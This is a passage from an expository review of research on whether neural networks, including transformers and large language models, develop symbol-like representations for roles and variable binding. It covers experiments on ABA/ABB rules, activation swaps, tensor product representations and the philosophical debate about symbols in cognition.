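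Only a small share of the keys and values needed information about names, and Qin and colleagues could edit them separately. In the stored values that lead from Alice's symbol to her name, they replaced "Alice" with "Daisy". When asked for Alice's daughter, the models still answered Beth, but when asked for Beth's mother, they answered Daisy. No family tree is consistent with both answers. The edit had changed the lookup from symbol to name but not the separate lookup from name to symbol.

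Qin and colleagues call their account an approximate, high-level description of the computation, and suspect that departures from it contribute to the models' flexibility. Their study uses a different task from the earlier work but is not fully independent of it. Jonathan Cohen co-wrote this study, the paper by Yang and colleagues, and the original ESBN paper. Taylor Webb, first author of the ESBN paper, is the senior author of the paper by Yang and colleagues. Feng and Steinhardt, at Berkeley, reached the idea of additive binding separately.

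## Whether data or architecture makes symbol-like mechanisms appear

The language models in which researchers have found symbol-like mechanisms are all transformers trained on huge amounts of varied text, so the mechanisms could come from the architecture, the text, or both. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tried to separate these causes by training small networks from random weights on one simple task and changing the data and the architecture independently. They conclude that varied data matter most and that the special features of transformers are unnecessary.

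### Training on ABA and ABB alone

Each prompt contains one complete example and the start of another. For instance, the right answer is "li" for the ABA prompt "ga ti ga li na" and "na" for the ABB prompt "ga ti ti li na". Li and Webb drew four different tokens at random for each prompt, so in the basic version of the task no token indicates which rule applies. Their standard model used the GPT-2 Small architecture, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and about 90 million parameters.

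The trained transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, the first part of the circuit that Yang and colleagues had found in Llama. Three heads in an early layer attended from the third token to the earlier token that matched it. Their outputs were similar for all prompts with the same rule, whatever the tokens.

In the rest of the circuit, the model kept the tokens for roles A and B in separate parts of its activity at the last position, instead of using symbolic induction and retrieval heads. Over the following layers, it rotated these parts, depending on the rule, until the right token was where the output layer could read it. Li and Webb checked this by training linear classifiers on one rule and testing them on the other. In the first five layers, the classifiers still identified a token's role when the rule changed, while in the last five they identified the right answer instead,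 both with 100 per cent accuracy.

Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads form only if the training data has more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. This is plausible, because a model that only has to choose between the last two tokens can do so without developing a general way of looking up roles.

### The role swap and the flip rate

The third token of the example fills role A in ABA and role B in ABB. Li and Webb averaged the model's activity at this token over 1,000 prompts for each rule. They built both sets from the same tokens, so the difference between the averages reflects the rule and not particular tokens. If e<sub>A,ℓ</sub> and e<sub>B,ℓ</sub> are the two averages at layer ℓ, and z<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activity at the third token of a new ABA prompt, the swap is

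z<sub>ℓ</sub> ← z<sub>ℓ</sub> − e<sub>A,ℓ</sub> + e<sub>B,ℓ</sub>

at every layer at once. For an ABB prompt, the two averages change places. The tokens themselves stay the same, so after the swap a model that reads "ga ti ga li na" should answer "na" instead of "li". The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the model gives exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires. This is a stricter measure than Yang and colleagues' patching score, which can rise without any change in the answer.

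A high flip rate means the model represents the difference between the rules in a form that works for many tokens and uses this representation to answer. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the difference separately for each token or make the comparison somewhere other than at the third token. The swap may also be stronger than the formula suggests. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so a change made in one layer would carry over and add to the change made in the next.

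### Four kinds of variety

| What varied | Least variety | Flip rate | Most variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens restricted to one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Near 100% |
| Number of rules | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

All four results point in the same direction, but they are not equally informative.

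With 200 training prompts, the models learned their training set but failed on new prompts, so they had no working rule to flip. The vocabulary contained 10,000 tokens, and 200 prompts with four different tokens each can include at most 800 of them, leaving at least 92 per cent unseen. The failure may therefore have as much to do with unfamiliar tokens as with too few examples of the rule.

**Role-token bias.** If "ga" and "li" fill only role A in training, and "ti" and "na" fill only role B, the model can identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing tokens. "Ga" in that position means ABA, and "ti" means ABB. Models trained on such data were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, even when every token had a fixed role.

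Li and Webb then tested the models with the roles reversed, as in "ti ga ti na li". With a vocabulary of 100, models trained with full bias failed this test, while those trained without bias passed. With a vocabulary of 10,000, models passed at every level of bias. The shortcut would also have fit their training data perfectly, but learning one comparison is presumably easier than learning the role of each of 10,000 tokens.

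The fall in the flip rate from 98 per cent to near zero adds less evidence for this than it seems to. According to the appendix, Li and Webb measured the rate on reversed prompts, which the most biased models were already getting wrong.

**Vocabulary size.** With 50 tokens there are about 11 million possible prompts, and the training set of 2 million covers nearly a fifth of them. A larger vocabulary makes each token rarer. In the theorem by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, ρ measures the variety of the data. It would be a quarter of the vocabulary size here, because each prompt uses four tokens. Increasing the vocabulary from 50 to 500 tokens would raise ρ from 12.5 to 125 and lower the part of the error limit that depends on ρ by about two thirds. The theorem applies to a simplified transformer with numerical answers, so only the direction of the effect is comparable.

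**Number of rules.** The models with two rules learned patterns of three items, while those with ten learned patterns of five, such as ABABA and ABCCC. Both used a vocabulary of 100. Because the patterns also became longer and more complex, the number of rules may not be the only cause of the higher flip rate.

### A late switch

Li and Webb measured flip rates across different vocabulary sizes and numbers of rules when each model first reached 95 per cent accuracy. When they continued training the models with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as long as reaching 95 per cent accuracy. A small vocabulary therefore delayed the symbol-like mechanism but did not prevent it.

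This delay probably also explains why two results seem to conflict. In the vocabulary experiment, unbiased models with two rules and 100 tokens had a flip rate of 5 per cent. In the bias experiment, whose training curves are also for a vocabulary of 100, unbiased models reached 98 per cent. The two figures would be compatible if the second was measured later in training.

Li and Webb compare the late switch to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later generalises to new ones. But these models already answered new prompts correctly before the switch. Li and Webb attribute this early success to first-order statistics, meaning associations of individual tokens. That can't be the full explanation, because in unbiased data individual tokens carry no information about the rule. The model may have learned a separate detector for each token, which responds when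 that token occurs in both first and third place. Fifty such detectors would handle every combination of the 50 tokens without any shared representation of role A.

Network size also mattered. Li and Webb trained a model with two layers and about 530,000 parameters on the 50-token task. When its accuracy converged, its flip rate was already 96 per cent, compared with 0 per cent for the 12-layer model. The small model took longer to learn the task but showed no sign of first learning a statistical solution, perhaps because it lacked the capacity for one. Changing only the size had as large an effect as changing the vocabulary. The paper's conclusion that the main cause is "data diversity, not architecture" therefore holds only if size does not count as architecture.

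### Removing parts of the transformer

Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that might help it handle symbols. They changed one feature at a time and used a vocabulary of 10,000.

| Network | Change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | None | 100% |
| Separate weights for each position | Fully connected layers no longer share weights across positions | 100% |
| Shared queries, keys and values | One matrix produces all three | 100% |
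| Learned comparison | A small network replaces the inner product of query and key | About 90% |
| Fully connected network | No attention | 100% |

No single feature was necessary, although the learned comparison gave less consistent results. However, Li and Webb tested the modified transformers only with the largest vocabulary, where even the standard model has no difficulty. Differences between architectures would be more likely to appear with few tokens or few examples.

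Using one matrix for queries and keys may even make the task easier. The network then transforms both vectors in the same way before comparing them, so identical tokens tend to get a high score from the start, much as they do with the plain inner product that worked best for Kerg and colleagues.

The fully connected network's results are more surprising. It takes all the token vectors side by side and passes them through four blocks of fully connected layers. All five runs reached a flip rate of 100 per cent. Role-token bias lowered its flip rate about as much as it lowered the transformer's. Like the transformer, it passed the reversed-role test at every level of bias when the vocabulary was large. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, while the transformer needed 20,000. It had only 17 million parameters, so the extra steps do not mean that it needed twice the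 computing power.

The fully connected network's flip rate is weaker evidence of a role representation than the transformer's. In a transformer, each token has its own stream of activity, and Li and Webb changed only the third token's stream. The fully connected network has no separate streams, so they changed its entire hidden vector in every block. The result shows that the network distinguishes the two rules in a way that carries over between tokens, but not that it assigns a role to the third token. Li and Webb acknowledge that they do not know how the network's mechanism works.

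### Binding entities to attributes

Li and Webb used a second task to test whether the findings extend to binding. The prompts are like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is Bob's attribute, "tall", but with arbitrary tokens in place of the words. Feng and Steinhardt had found that language models solve such problems by giving both members of a pair the same identifier. Li and Webb estimated the identifiers of the first and second pairs from the activity at the final token, then swapped them. To check whether the swap worked for new entities, they used half of the entities for the estimate and tested the swap on the other half.

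Both the transformer and a fully connected network with eight blocks reached a flip rate of 100 per cent. The rate was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens, but close to 100 per cent with all larger vocabularies.

The effect of bias is harder to explain. When every token was always an entity or always an attribute in training, the flip rate fell to 44 per cent. In the ABA task, a token's fixed role reveals the rule, but here, knowing that "Bob" is always an entity doesn't help the model find his attribute, because the pairs change with every prompt. So bias must affect the mechanism or the measurement in some way other than offering this kind of shortcut.

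### Why the impossibility proof still stands

For two reasons, the success of the fully connected network does not contradict the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that such networks fail on unseen symbols however much data they get.

Li and Webb drew the test tokens from the same vocabulary as the training tokens and report no test with tokens kept out of training. By the time the fully connected network reached its best accuracy, it had processed about 960,000 prompts, and each of the 10,000 tokens had appeared in nearly 400 of them on average. The ordinary test therefore covers new combinations of familiar tokens, and the reversed-role test covers familiar tokens in new roles.

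The other reason is that the proof covers only networks with a separate input unit for every symbol at every position. Li and Webb's network instead looks up the same vector for a token wherever it occurs. Even without attention, its design therefore includes a shared code for the same entity in different positions, which is one of the things a rule like ABA requires.

If the network shares vectors between positions, the proof would not apply to it even if the test tokens were new, but the network might still fail on those tokens. Unlike Tong and Pehlevan's networks that succeeded on unseen symbols, it trains its token vectors and reuses them to produce the answer. The standard transformers in *To See the Unseen* failed on new names under similar conditions. Testing the network on held-out tokens, with and without frozen vectors, would settle whether it fails too.

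### How much data each design needs

Li and Webb's models needed far more data than the ESBN, which processes entities and rules in separate streams. The closest comparison is with the ESBN's identity-rules task, which uses the patterns ABA, ABB and AAA.

| | ESBN, identity rules | Transformer trained by Li and Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Entities available for training | 5 | 10,000 |
| Different training problems | 7,200, or 300 ignoring the order of the options | 100,000 |
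| Test entities | Kept out of training | Same vocabulary as in training |
| Possible answers | 4 | 10,000 |
| Result | 99.2% accuracy | 100% flip rate |

On its other three tasks, the ESBN trained on at most a few hundred problems. It learned within 6,400 presentations when all the characters were available, whereas Li and Webb's transformer needed about 480,000 to reach its best accuracy.

These figures do not give an exact ratio, because producing one of 10,000 tokens is harder than choosing one of four options, and accuracy and flip rate measure different things. Li and Webb varied the number of prompts only with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, so a few thousand prompts might be enough with a smaller vocabulary.

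The two studies are still compatible. The architecture made a large difference when there were only five training characters, but with thousands of tokens and abundant examples, networks learned to apply the rule without separate streams or even attention. So a built-in comparison and varied training data can each make up for the lack of the other.

This is further evidence that networks don't need the built-in variable binding that Webb and colleagues had proposed. Taylor Webb is an author of both papers, and the newer one takes a more moderate view, that inner products may make learning more efficient but are not necessary if the data are varied enough. When there are only a few examples, a network may need that efficiency to learn the rule at all.

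### Which kinds of variety help

Other recent studies support the importance of varied data, but they also show that some kinds of variety help more than others. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analysed a task in which a trigger token occurs twice and the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. In training, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. With three fillers in each place, the sequence is

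x x x **t o** x x x **t**

and the answer, "o", is exactly in the middle. A model can therefore copy the middle token or look for the earlier trigger. Both methods are perfect on the training data, but only the second works when the two numbers of fillers differ.

Which method the model learns depends on how much the number of fillers varies between sequences. If q<sub>ℓ</sub> is the share of training sequences with ℓ fillers in each place, the relevant measure is

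R = max<sub>ℓ</sub>(q<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ) / Σ<sub>ℓ</sub>(q<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ)

R is 1 if every sequence has the same number of fillers. It is 0.34 if the number varies uniformly from 1 to 10, and 0.14 if it varies uniformly from 10 to 19. Kawata and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to look for the trigger if R is low enough, and fails on some sequences with unequal gaps if R is too high. The threshold falls in proportion to the number of different trigger tokens. More triggers therefore make the general method harder to learn, because the training signal for each one is weaker. Variety helps when it is in the feature the shortcut depends on, which here is the position of the answer.

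The proof covers only one large training step for each of the model's two weight matrices, and the model receives the identity of the previous token in its input. Experiments with ordinary training showed a similar transition. The general method in this task is an induction head, which matches a particular token rather than an abstract role. The result therefore supports Li and Webb's account of how data determine which mechanism a model learns, but it does not explain where roles come from.

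Larger training sets are usually more varied, so the effects of size and variety are also easy to confuse. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) separated the two in experiments on images that combine several concepts. Accuracy dropped by 27 to 95 per cent on combinations missing from training, and adding more images of the familiar combinations was not enough to fix this. Networks did better when the training set included more combinations of values, or more values of a concept even at the same total size.

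A lack of variety in the training data can also make one kind of generalisation look harder than another. Earlier studies found that transformers generalise better to familiar words in new places than to new sentence structures. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) traces this difference to the datasets, COGS and SLOG, whose training sentences varied less in structure than in words. With more varied versions of the datasets, new structures were not significantly harder. The order of the terms in the required answers also affected the results.

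Models may need varied training data to keep an ability as well as to acquire it. In *To See the Unseen*, transformers with extra copying heads learned early in training to copy unseen names when trained on 600, 2,400 or 9,600 names, but only those trained on 9,600 could still do it at the end. Li and Webb's models changed in the opposite direction, switching to the more general solution after long training. An important difference between the tests is that Li and Webb's models kept training with the test tokens, whereas unseen names never occur as correct answers, so further training teaches a model to avoid them.

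Training settings can also matter, alongside data and architecture. Tong and Pehlevan found that networks whose hidden layer changes a lot in training also did better on images of shapes made of five squares, where the network had to recognise a new shape even after rotation. But with photographs, a moderate setting worked better than the most extreme one, possibly because at the most extreme setting the network had started to fit individual training images.

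## When a learned representation counts as a symbol

Yang and colleagues call the attention heads they found in Llama an "emergent symbolic architecture", while Li and Webb use the term "symbol-like representations". In their review, Webb and colleagues describe the role vectors of the ESBN, the network with separate entity and rule streams, as learned "symbols", with the quotation marks in the original. Whether the word fits depends on what one requires of a symbol, and people who disagree about networks often have different requirements.

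### Five requirements

The name `first` in the function `is_aba` is a clear case of a symbol, and it has five properties that one could also require of a learned representation. The name stays the same whether it refers to "ga" or "wo" (invariance). A programmer can assign any string to it, including one that nobody has used before (free binding). The function uses it to produce the answer (causal role). It combines with other names in a regular way, so a program that can compare `first` with `second` can also compare `second` with `third` (systematic combination). These operations work without error, so the program retrieves exactly the string it stored (exactness).

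A representation can have some of these properties without the others. A label that the rest of the network doesn't use can be invariant, but it has no causal role. In a network with a separate detector for every syllable in every position, the detectors can cause correct answers, but none of them is invariant. The term "symbol-like" usually requires invariance and a causal role but not exactness.

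### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto a few dimensions | Vectors for one role lie close together whatever the entity | Differences in the other dimensions, and whether the network uses the vectors |
| Similarity analysis | How far similarity over all dimensions follows the role or the entity | Whether the network uses the vectors |
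| Patching | Changing the activity changes the answer | Whether the same change would work for other entities |
| Held-out pairs of role and entity | Roles and entities combine by a general rule | Whether the network uses that rule, unless the test measures its answers |

A projection can hide a difference that affects later computation. If two vectors differ by 0.1 only in a dimension missing from the plot, they look identical, but a weight of 50 in the next layer would turn the difference into 5. Similarity analysis includes every dimension, but a representation can correlate highly with the role pattern and still depend slightly on the entity.

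Patching is the only one of these methods that tests causation directly, but it doesn't always test invariance. Yang and colleagues copied activity between an ABA and an ABB prompt that contained the same tokens. A model with separate codes for "iac as A" and "iac as B" could pass this test, because the copied activity would include the right code. Li and Webb's swap used averages over many prompts, so it is better evidence that the same change of role works for many tokens.

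Exactness has to be shown from a network's design, because no finite number of tests can establish it. Even if an intervention works in 100 cases out of 100, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The ESBN's design makes its controller exactly invariant, because the controller must do the same thing in any two problems with the same similarity scores. Its retrieval is inexact, however, because softmax always mixes in a little of the other role vectors.

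### Binding by multiplication

Systematic combination is difficult if a single vector has to hold several entities and their roles. If "ga" is (2, 1) and "li" is (0, 3), adding them gives (2, 4) for both "ga li" and "li ga", so the order is lost. Adding a vector for each role doesn't help, since "ga" + first + "li" + second is the same sum as "li" + first + "ga" + second. The binding identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models can work by addition because a transformer has a separate vector for each token.

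In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying instead. The tensor product of an entity vector and a role vector is a table with every number of one multiplied by every number of the other. A tensor product representation adds up the tables for all the pairs. Let the role "first" be (1, 1) and "second" be (1, −1):

| | "ga" as first | "li" as second | Sum for "ga li" | Sum for "li ga" |
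|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, −2 |
| Bottom row | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 | 4, 2 |

The two orders now have different sums. To find out what fills a role, one takes the inner product of each row with the role vector and divides by the role vector's inner product with itself, which is 2 here. For "ga li", the role "first" gives

(2 + 2)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1

which is "ga". The role "second" gives (2 − 2)/2 = 0 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is "li". A new syllable with any other two numbers could take either place, and the same calculation would recover it exactly.

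Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If the role vectors are not perpendicular, the calculation has to use adjusted vectors in their place. With three roles and only two numbers in each role vector, no calculation can recover every possible entity exactly.

A table of this kind has 32,768 entries when the entity vector has 128 numbers and the role vector has 256, and each level of nesting multiplies the size again. Chuma and colleagues cite Marcus's estimate that a structure with five levels would need about ten million units.

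The ESBN's memory is closely related. Without the softmax, the gate and the confidence values, it would retrieve

Σ<sub>i</sub> (z<sub>i</sub> · z<sub>t</sub>) r<sub>i</sub>

which is what one gets by adding up the tensor products of the stored pairs and using the current entity vector to look up a role. The ESBN keeps the pairs in separate rows instead of adding them, and softmax makes the best match stand out.

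### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

Smolensky offered tensor products as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary networks arrive at the same structure through training. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. The researchers decide which entities and roles an input contains. For the list "Q M Z", the entities are the letters, and the roles might be positions counted from the left.
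2. They train a simple model to imitate the vector E that the network produces for each input. This model can only compute W(Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> ⊗ r<sub>i</sub>) + b, where f<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>i</sub> are entity and role vectors and ⊗ is the tensor product. The matrix W and the vector b stretch, rotate and shift the result. Training sets all of these numbers.
3. They put the imitation in the place of E and count how often the rest of the network still produces the entire right answer.

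| Networks | Task | Result with the best role scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Four small architectures, ten runs each | Copy, reverse or interleave up to six letters | At least 97.3% on average for every architecture and task |
| Seven language models | Rebuild a list or sentence from the model's vector for the full stop after it | About as accurate as with the model's own vector, or better |
| GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights | Arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs, three ways of rewriting a sentence | Within 2.4 points of the model's own accuracy |

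Not every role scheme fit the networks. Positions counted from the left approximated recurrent networks that reverse lists poorly, while positions counted from the right worked almost as well as using both. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles but did worse than one with 21 roles based on position. A scheme that gave every letter the same role worked for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, but failed on the other three tasks.

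In the language-model experiment on full stops, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to rebuild the sentence, so this shows what the vectors contain but not what the language model does with them. In varied sentences, roles based on word order fitted better than roles based on grammar. In the GPT-OSS experiment, imitations replaced the model's vectors for the task input in every layer, and the model itself had to answer from them. The best roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object". The researchers wrote a parser for each task to assign these roles, so DISCOVER confirmed a structure they had proposed and did not find one by itself.

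McCoy and colleagues also edited single pairs. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the fitted contribution of "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its contribution as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then nearly always answered as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits worked in 98.0 per cent of cases for adjectives and 89.2 per cent for prepositional phrases, with an average of 90.3 per cent across 31 kinds of edit.

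Replacing one entity with another worked almost as well when the researchers changed only the vectors of the entity's token, but changing a role this way worked much less well. Information about roles therefore seems to be spread over the vectors of several tokens, unlike in a program that keeps each variable at one address.

### Pairs left out of the fit

A good fit doesn't prove that roles and entities are separate, because the fitted model could store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. McCoy and colleagues therefore left out some pairs when they fitted DISCOVER, for instance by excluding every list with C in third place, and then tested the fit on inputs that contained those pairs.

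Suppose three letters of a list are in places that the fitted model never saw them in. If the network had no general way of combining letters with places, the best one could do would be to put the other letters where they belong and guess the order of these three. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so the guess would be right one time in six. For *n* such pairs, the chance is

1/*n*!

With a single letter-place pair, chance accuracy is 100 per cent because only one letter and one place remain, so the test is informative only with several pairs.

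Nearly all the networks, including the seven language models, did clearly better than this baseline, although some of the small networks varied a lot between runs. The exceptions were the standard transformer trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. Each arithmetic problem has only three numbers, which may be too few for a clear result. McCoy and colleagues note that noise can also hide systematic structure.

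These exceptions show that neither a good fit nor a successful intervention is enough to establish systematic combination. DISCOVER imitated the interleaving transformer almost perfectly when the pairs were familiar. In arithmetic, replacing a number in GPT-OSS's representation changed the answer as predicted in 97.8 per cent of cases.

The test is also of limited use for judging rule learning, because its results support systematic combination among known entities but provide little evidence about free binding to new ones. McCoy and colleagues left pairs out of the analysis but not out of the networks' training. Every entity was familiar, and DISCOVER has no vector for an entity it was never fitted to.

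A network could have systematic representations and still fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues note that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that training may give a systematic form only to the pairs of word and role that occur in it. Similarly, a system that looks up a separate vector for every word could learn vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". But if "queen" were missing from training, its vector would not have been adjusted to fit this pattern.

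### Whether a successful network must implement symbols

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A symbol system has this property by construction, because the same parts can fill either role. The neural networks of the time did not guarantee it, so Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected them as models of the mind. They held that any network that behaved systematically would have to implement a symbol system, so a theory of thought would still be a theory of symbols.

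Marcus's best example is the made-up verb "blicket". English speakers who have just learned that people "blicket" can say that they "blicketed" yesterday. The rule adds "-ed" to the variable "verb stem", whatever verb fills it.

Chuma and colleagues add that binding has to be exact. Their memory design shifts the bits of an entity and combines them with the bits of a role by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. For example, if the role is 1010 and the entity is 0110, moving the entity's bits one place to the left, with the first going to the end, gives 1100, and XOR with the role gives 0110. A second XOR with the role returns 1100, and moving the bits back returns the original 0110. They argue that an approximate method returns only something similar to the entity, so the parts were mixed and never properly composed.

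This is too strict for familiar entities, because a system can replace a noisy result with the nearest entity it knows. For a new entity, it may have no known entity to substitute, so approximate binding is most likely to cause problems in the cases that interest Marcus. But a small error matters only if it changes the answer. Chuma and colleagues report no cognitive experiments or comparisons with language models on any language task.

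*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn, that specialised networks can be more systematic than they claimed and that people can be less systematic than they claimed. The networks in McCoy and colleagues' study support a weaker form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The networks' representations had parts and roles, but these were approximate and came from training.

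### Whether networks make symbols unnecessary

David Rumelhart and James McClelland drew the opposite conclusion. In the 1980s they trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs without giving it a rule, and it handled regular and irregular forms with the same connections. Much of language likewise follows patterns that hold to a degree, have clusters of exceptions and depend on meaning, which a theory built from discrete rules has to handle as additions to those rules. McClelland and others later called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". The strongest evidence for this view comes from modern AI, where the best systems for language, code and mathematics are neural networks built without an explicit grammar or logic.

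McCoy and colleagues reply that these systems lack explicit symbols but have implicit symbolic structure. Their evidence is good for the tasks they chose, but a short program could solve each of those tasks perfectly. Someone who agrees with Rumelhart and McClelland could accept that networks represent roles when a task consists of roles, but still deny that this explains how networks understand ordinary conversation.

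### Whether networks approximate symbols

Smolensky, who co-wrote the 2026 study, took a middle position in 1988. He held that symbols do help explain how a network works, but that the network only approximates them. McCoy and colleagues point out that their edits' average success rate of 90.3 per cent is far too high for a system without symbolic structure and too low for a true symbol system.

The second half of this argument is weak. An edit can fail because the network isn't fully symbolic, but also because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted them imperfectly.

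The full stops provide better evidence. The network that rebuilt sentences from GPT-OSS's middle layer got 71 per cent exactly right from the model's own vectors, on which it had been trained, and 96 per cent from DISCOVER's imitations of them. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors contain a symbolic structure blurred by something else, and that the imitation removes the blur. This is reasonable, but the blur may be information that GPT-OSS needs for other purposes. The researchers chose the task of rebuilding the sentence word for word, and there is no particular reason to expect this vector to be optimised for it.

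This position and its rivals disagree about whether the departures from exact symbols are noise or are useful to the model. If they are noise, replacing the model's vectors with exactly symbolic approximations should never hurt performance much. If they encode the graded knowledge that Rumelhart and McClelland had in mind, the replacement should hurt performance on tasks that mix rules with meaning and exceptions. McCoy and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

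### Whether symbols describe only the problem

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses to solve it. Aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, but they do it with feathers and muscles. Similarly, logic and grammar might describe the problems a mind solves without being part of its machinery.

Griffiths and colleagues find this a "very reasonable" way to settle the dispute. They argue that people once took flexible combination, novelty and fast learning as signs of symbols in the mind's machinery, but neural networks now show much the same abilities, so such behaviour no longer distinguishes symbolic procedures from others. They leave open whether the machinery contains symbols, but say that anyone who claims it does needs new evidence, or a better understanding of how networks produce such behaviour by implementing symbolic systems.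 They expect the truth to lie between full implementation and no symbols at all.

Some of this evidence comes from work on language models, which explains how R. Thomas McCoy and Taylor Webb could write the paper with Griffiths and also take part in studies that report symbolic mechanisms inside networks. Yang and colleagues conclude that their results point to a resolution of the debate. This is sound for the procedures of one language model, but it doesn't follow that people use the same procedures, because different machinery can produce the same behaviour.

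In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) go further than Griffiths and colleagues. They propose that symbols are mainly tools for communication, and that people also use them to describe and guide their own thinking, which consists of patterns of neural activity. This view fits words better than roles, because people don't say "first item" when they recognise "wo fe wo", and the ESBN's role vectors are used only inside the network.

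### The objection that the symbols are built in

The ESBN's designers built in its separate streams and pointer-like memory, so a fair objection is that its symbols did not emerge from training. The best way to test this objection is to check what the network can do before any training.

The architecture already meets several of the requirements without any training. In their review, Webb and colleagues say that separating the streams "guarantees" that the controller's representations are abstract. The memory will pair a role with any entity vector, and the controller has little besides retrieved roles to base its answer on.

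An untrained ESBN lacks distinct roles. Webb and colleagues started all the biases (constants that a network adds to its sums) at zero, and the controller's state and its first two inputs are also zero. Any weighted sum of zeros is zero, so the first two role vectors both consist entirely of zeros and can't serve as different symbols. The third item then retrieves zeros with a confidence of about 0.97 in both ABA and ABB, so the controller receives the same input in both cases and can't distinguish the patterns.

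Training has to make the roles different. In their ICLR Blog Track article, Daigavane and colleagues plotted the role vectors over the first 100 training steps. In the same/different task, the vectors for the two time steps moved apart, and neither came to depend on the character.

Webb and colleagues base their reply to the objection on this kind of learning. In earlier models of binding, whether they used tensor products or units that fire in synchrony, the modeller generally specified the roles in advance. The ESBN has to learn its roles from right and wrong answers. Webb and colleagues also distinguish it from neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a conventional symbolic program.

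The objection correctly identifies what makes the roles behave like symbols, although the reply is right about what they represent. In the picture tasks, the learned part may also be quite small. The role vectors seem mainly to record an item's place in the sequence, and other designs perform as well with fixed position markers or no role vectors at all. The network still has to learn which comparisons matter and how to use them to reach an answer.

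The objection also applies to transformers, but less strongly. Attention gives them a built-in way to retrieve information, but their architecture doesn't separate entities from roles. This makes them better for studying how binding arises from training. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* studies this using programs in which one variable may refer to another, so the network has to follow up to four assignments to find a value while ignoring irrelevant chains. Li and Webb's fully connected network answers the objection better because it also lacks attention.

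A trained network can have symbols even if its data came from symbolic systems. The rule that generates the examples is outside the network, which still has to develop something inside that works for all of them. Language models train on code, mathematics and grammatical text, all of which come from symbolic systems, and a program generated Li and Webb's ABA prompts. McCoy and colleagues accept that symbolic structure may emerge only from such data. The objection that the symbols were built into the data resembles Marcus's complaint in 1999 that the rule was hidden in the feedback. It is a serious point about where children could get their symbols.

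### Leftover information about the entity

The symbol abstraction heads in Llama mainly represent roles, but their output also varies somewhat with the token. Whether that output still counts as a symbol depends on how later layers process the variation.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first is 1 for role A and −1 for role B, and the second depends on the token, with 0.4 for "ga" and −0.3 for "li". In role A, "ga" gives (1, 0.4) and "li" gives (1, −0.3). If the next layer uses only the first number, it gets 1 both times, and the token has no effect. If it adds the two numbers, it gets 1.4 and 0.7. Both sums are positive, so their sign still indicates role A. But an unusual token whose second number is −1.2 would give −0.2 in role A, and the negative sign would wrongly indicate role B.

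Leftover information may therefore go unnoticed with ordinary tokens and cause errors with unusual ones. Yang and colleagues' classifier identified roles almost perfectly on tokens it had not been trained on, so some direction does carry the role across tokens. Testing whether the model relies on that direction alone would require changing only the activity along it and including tokens whose vectors are far from the average.

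Human reasoning also depends on content. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, such as D, K, 3 and 7, and a rule, such as "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". They must choose the cards that could prove the rule false, which are D and 7. Most people get this wrong, but they do much better with a realistic rule, such as "anyone drinking beer must be over 18". *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and language models on this task and two others. Both did better with realistic rules. The believability of an argument's conclusion also influenced whether both judged the argument valid. On simpler inferences, content made relatively little difference for people or models.

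People, too, would often fail a test that required a symbol to produce the same behaviour whatever it was bound to. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that networks trained to behave symbolically may model human thinking more accurately than pure symbol systems. In their review, Webb and colleagues suggest that a relational bottleneck that lets through a controlled amount of information about entities might reproduce these failures.

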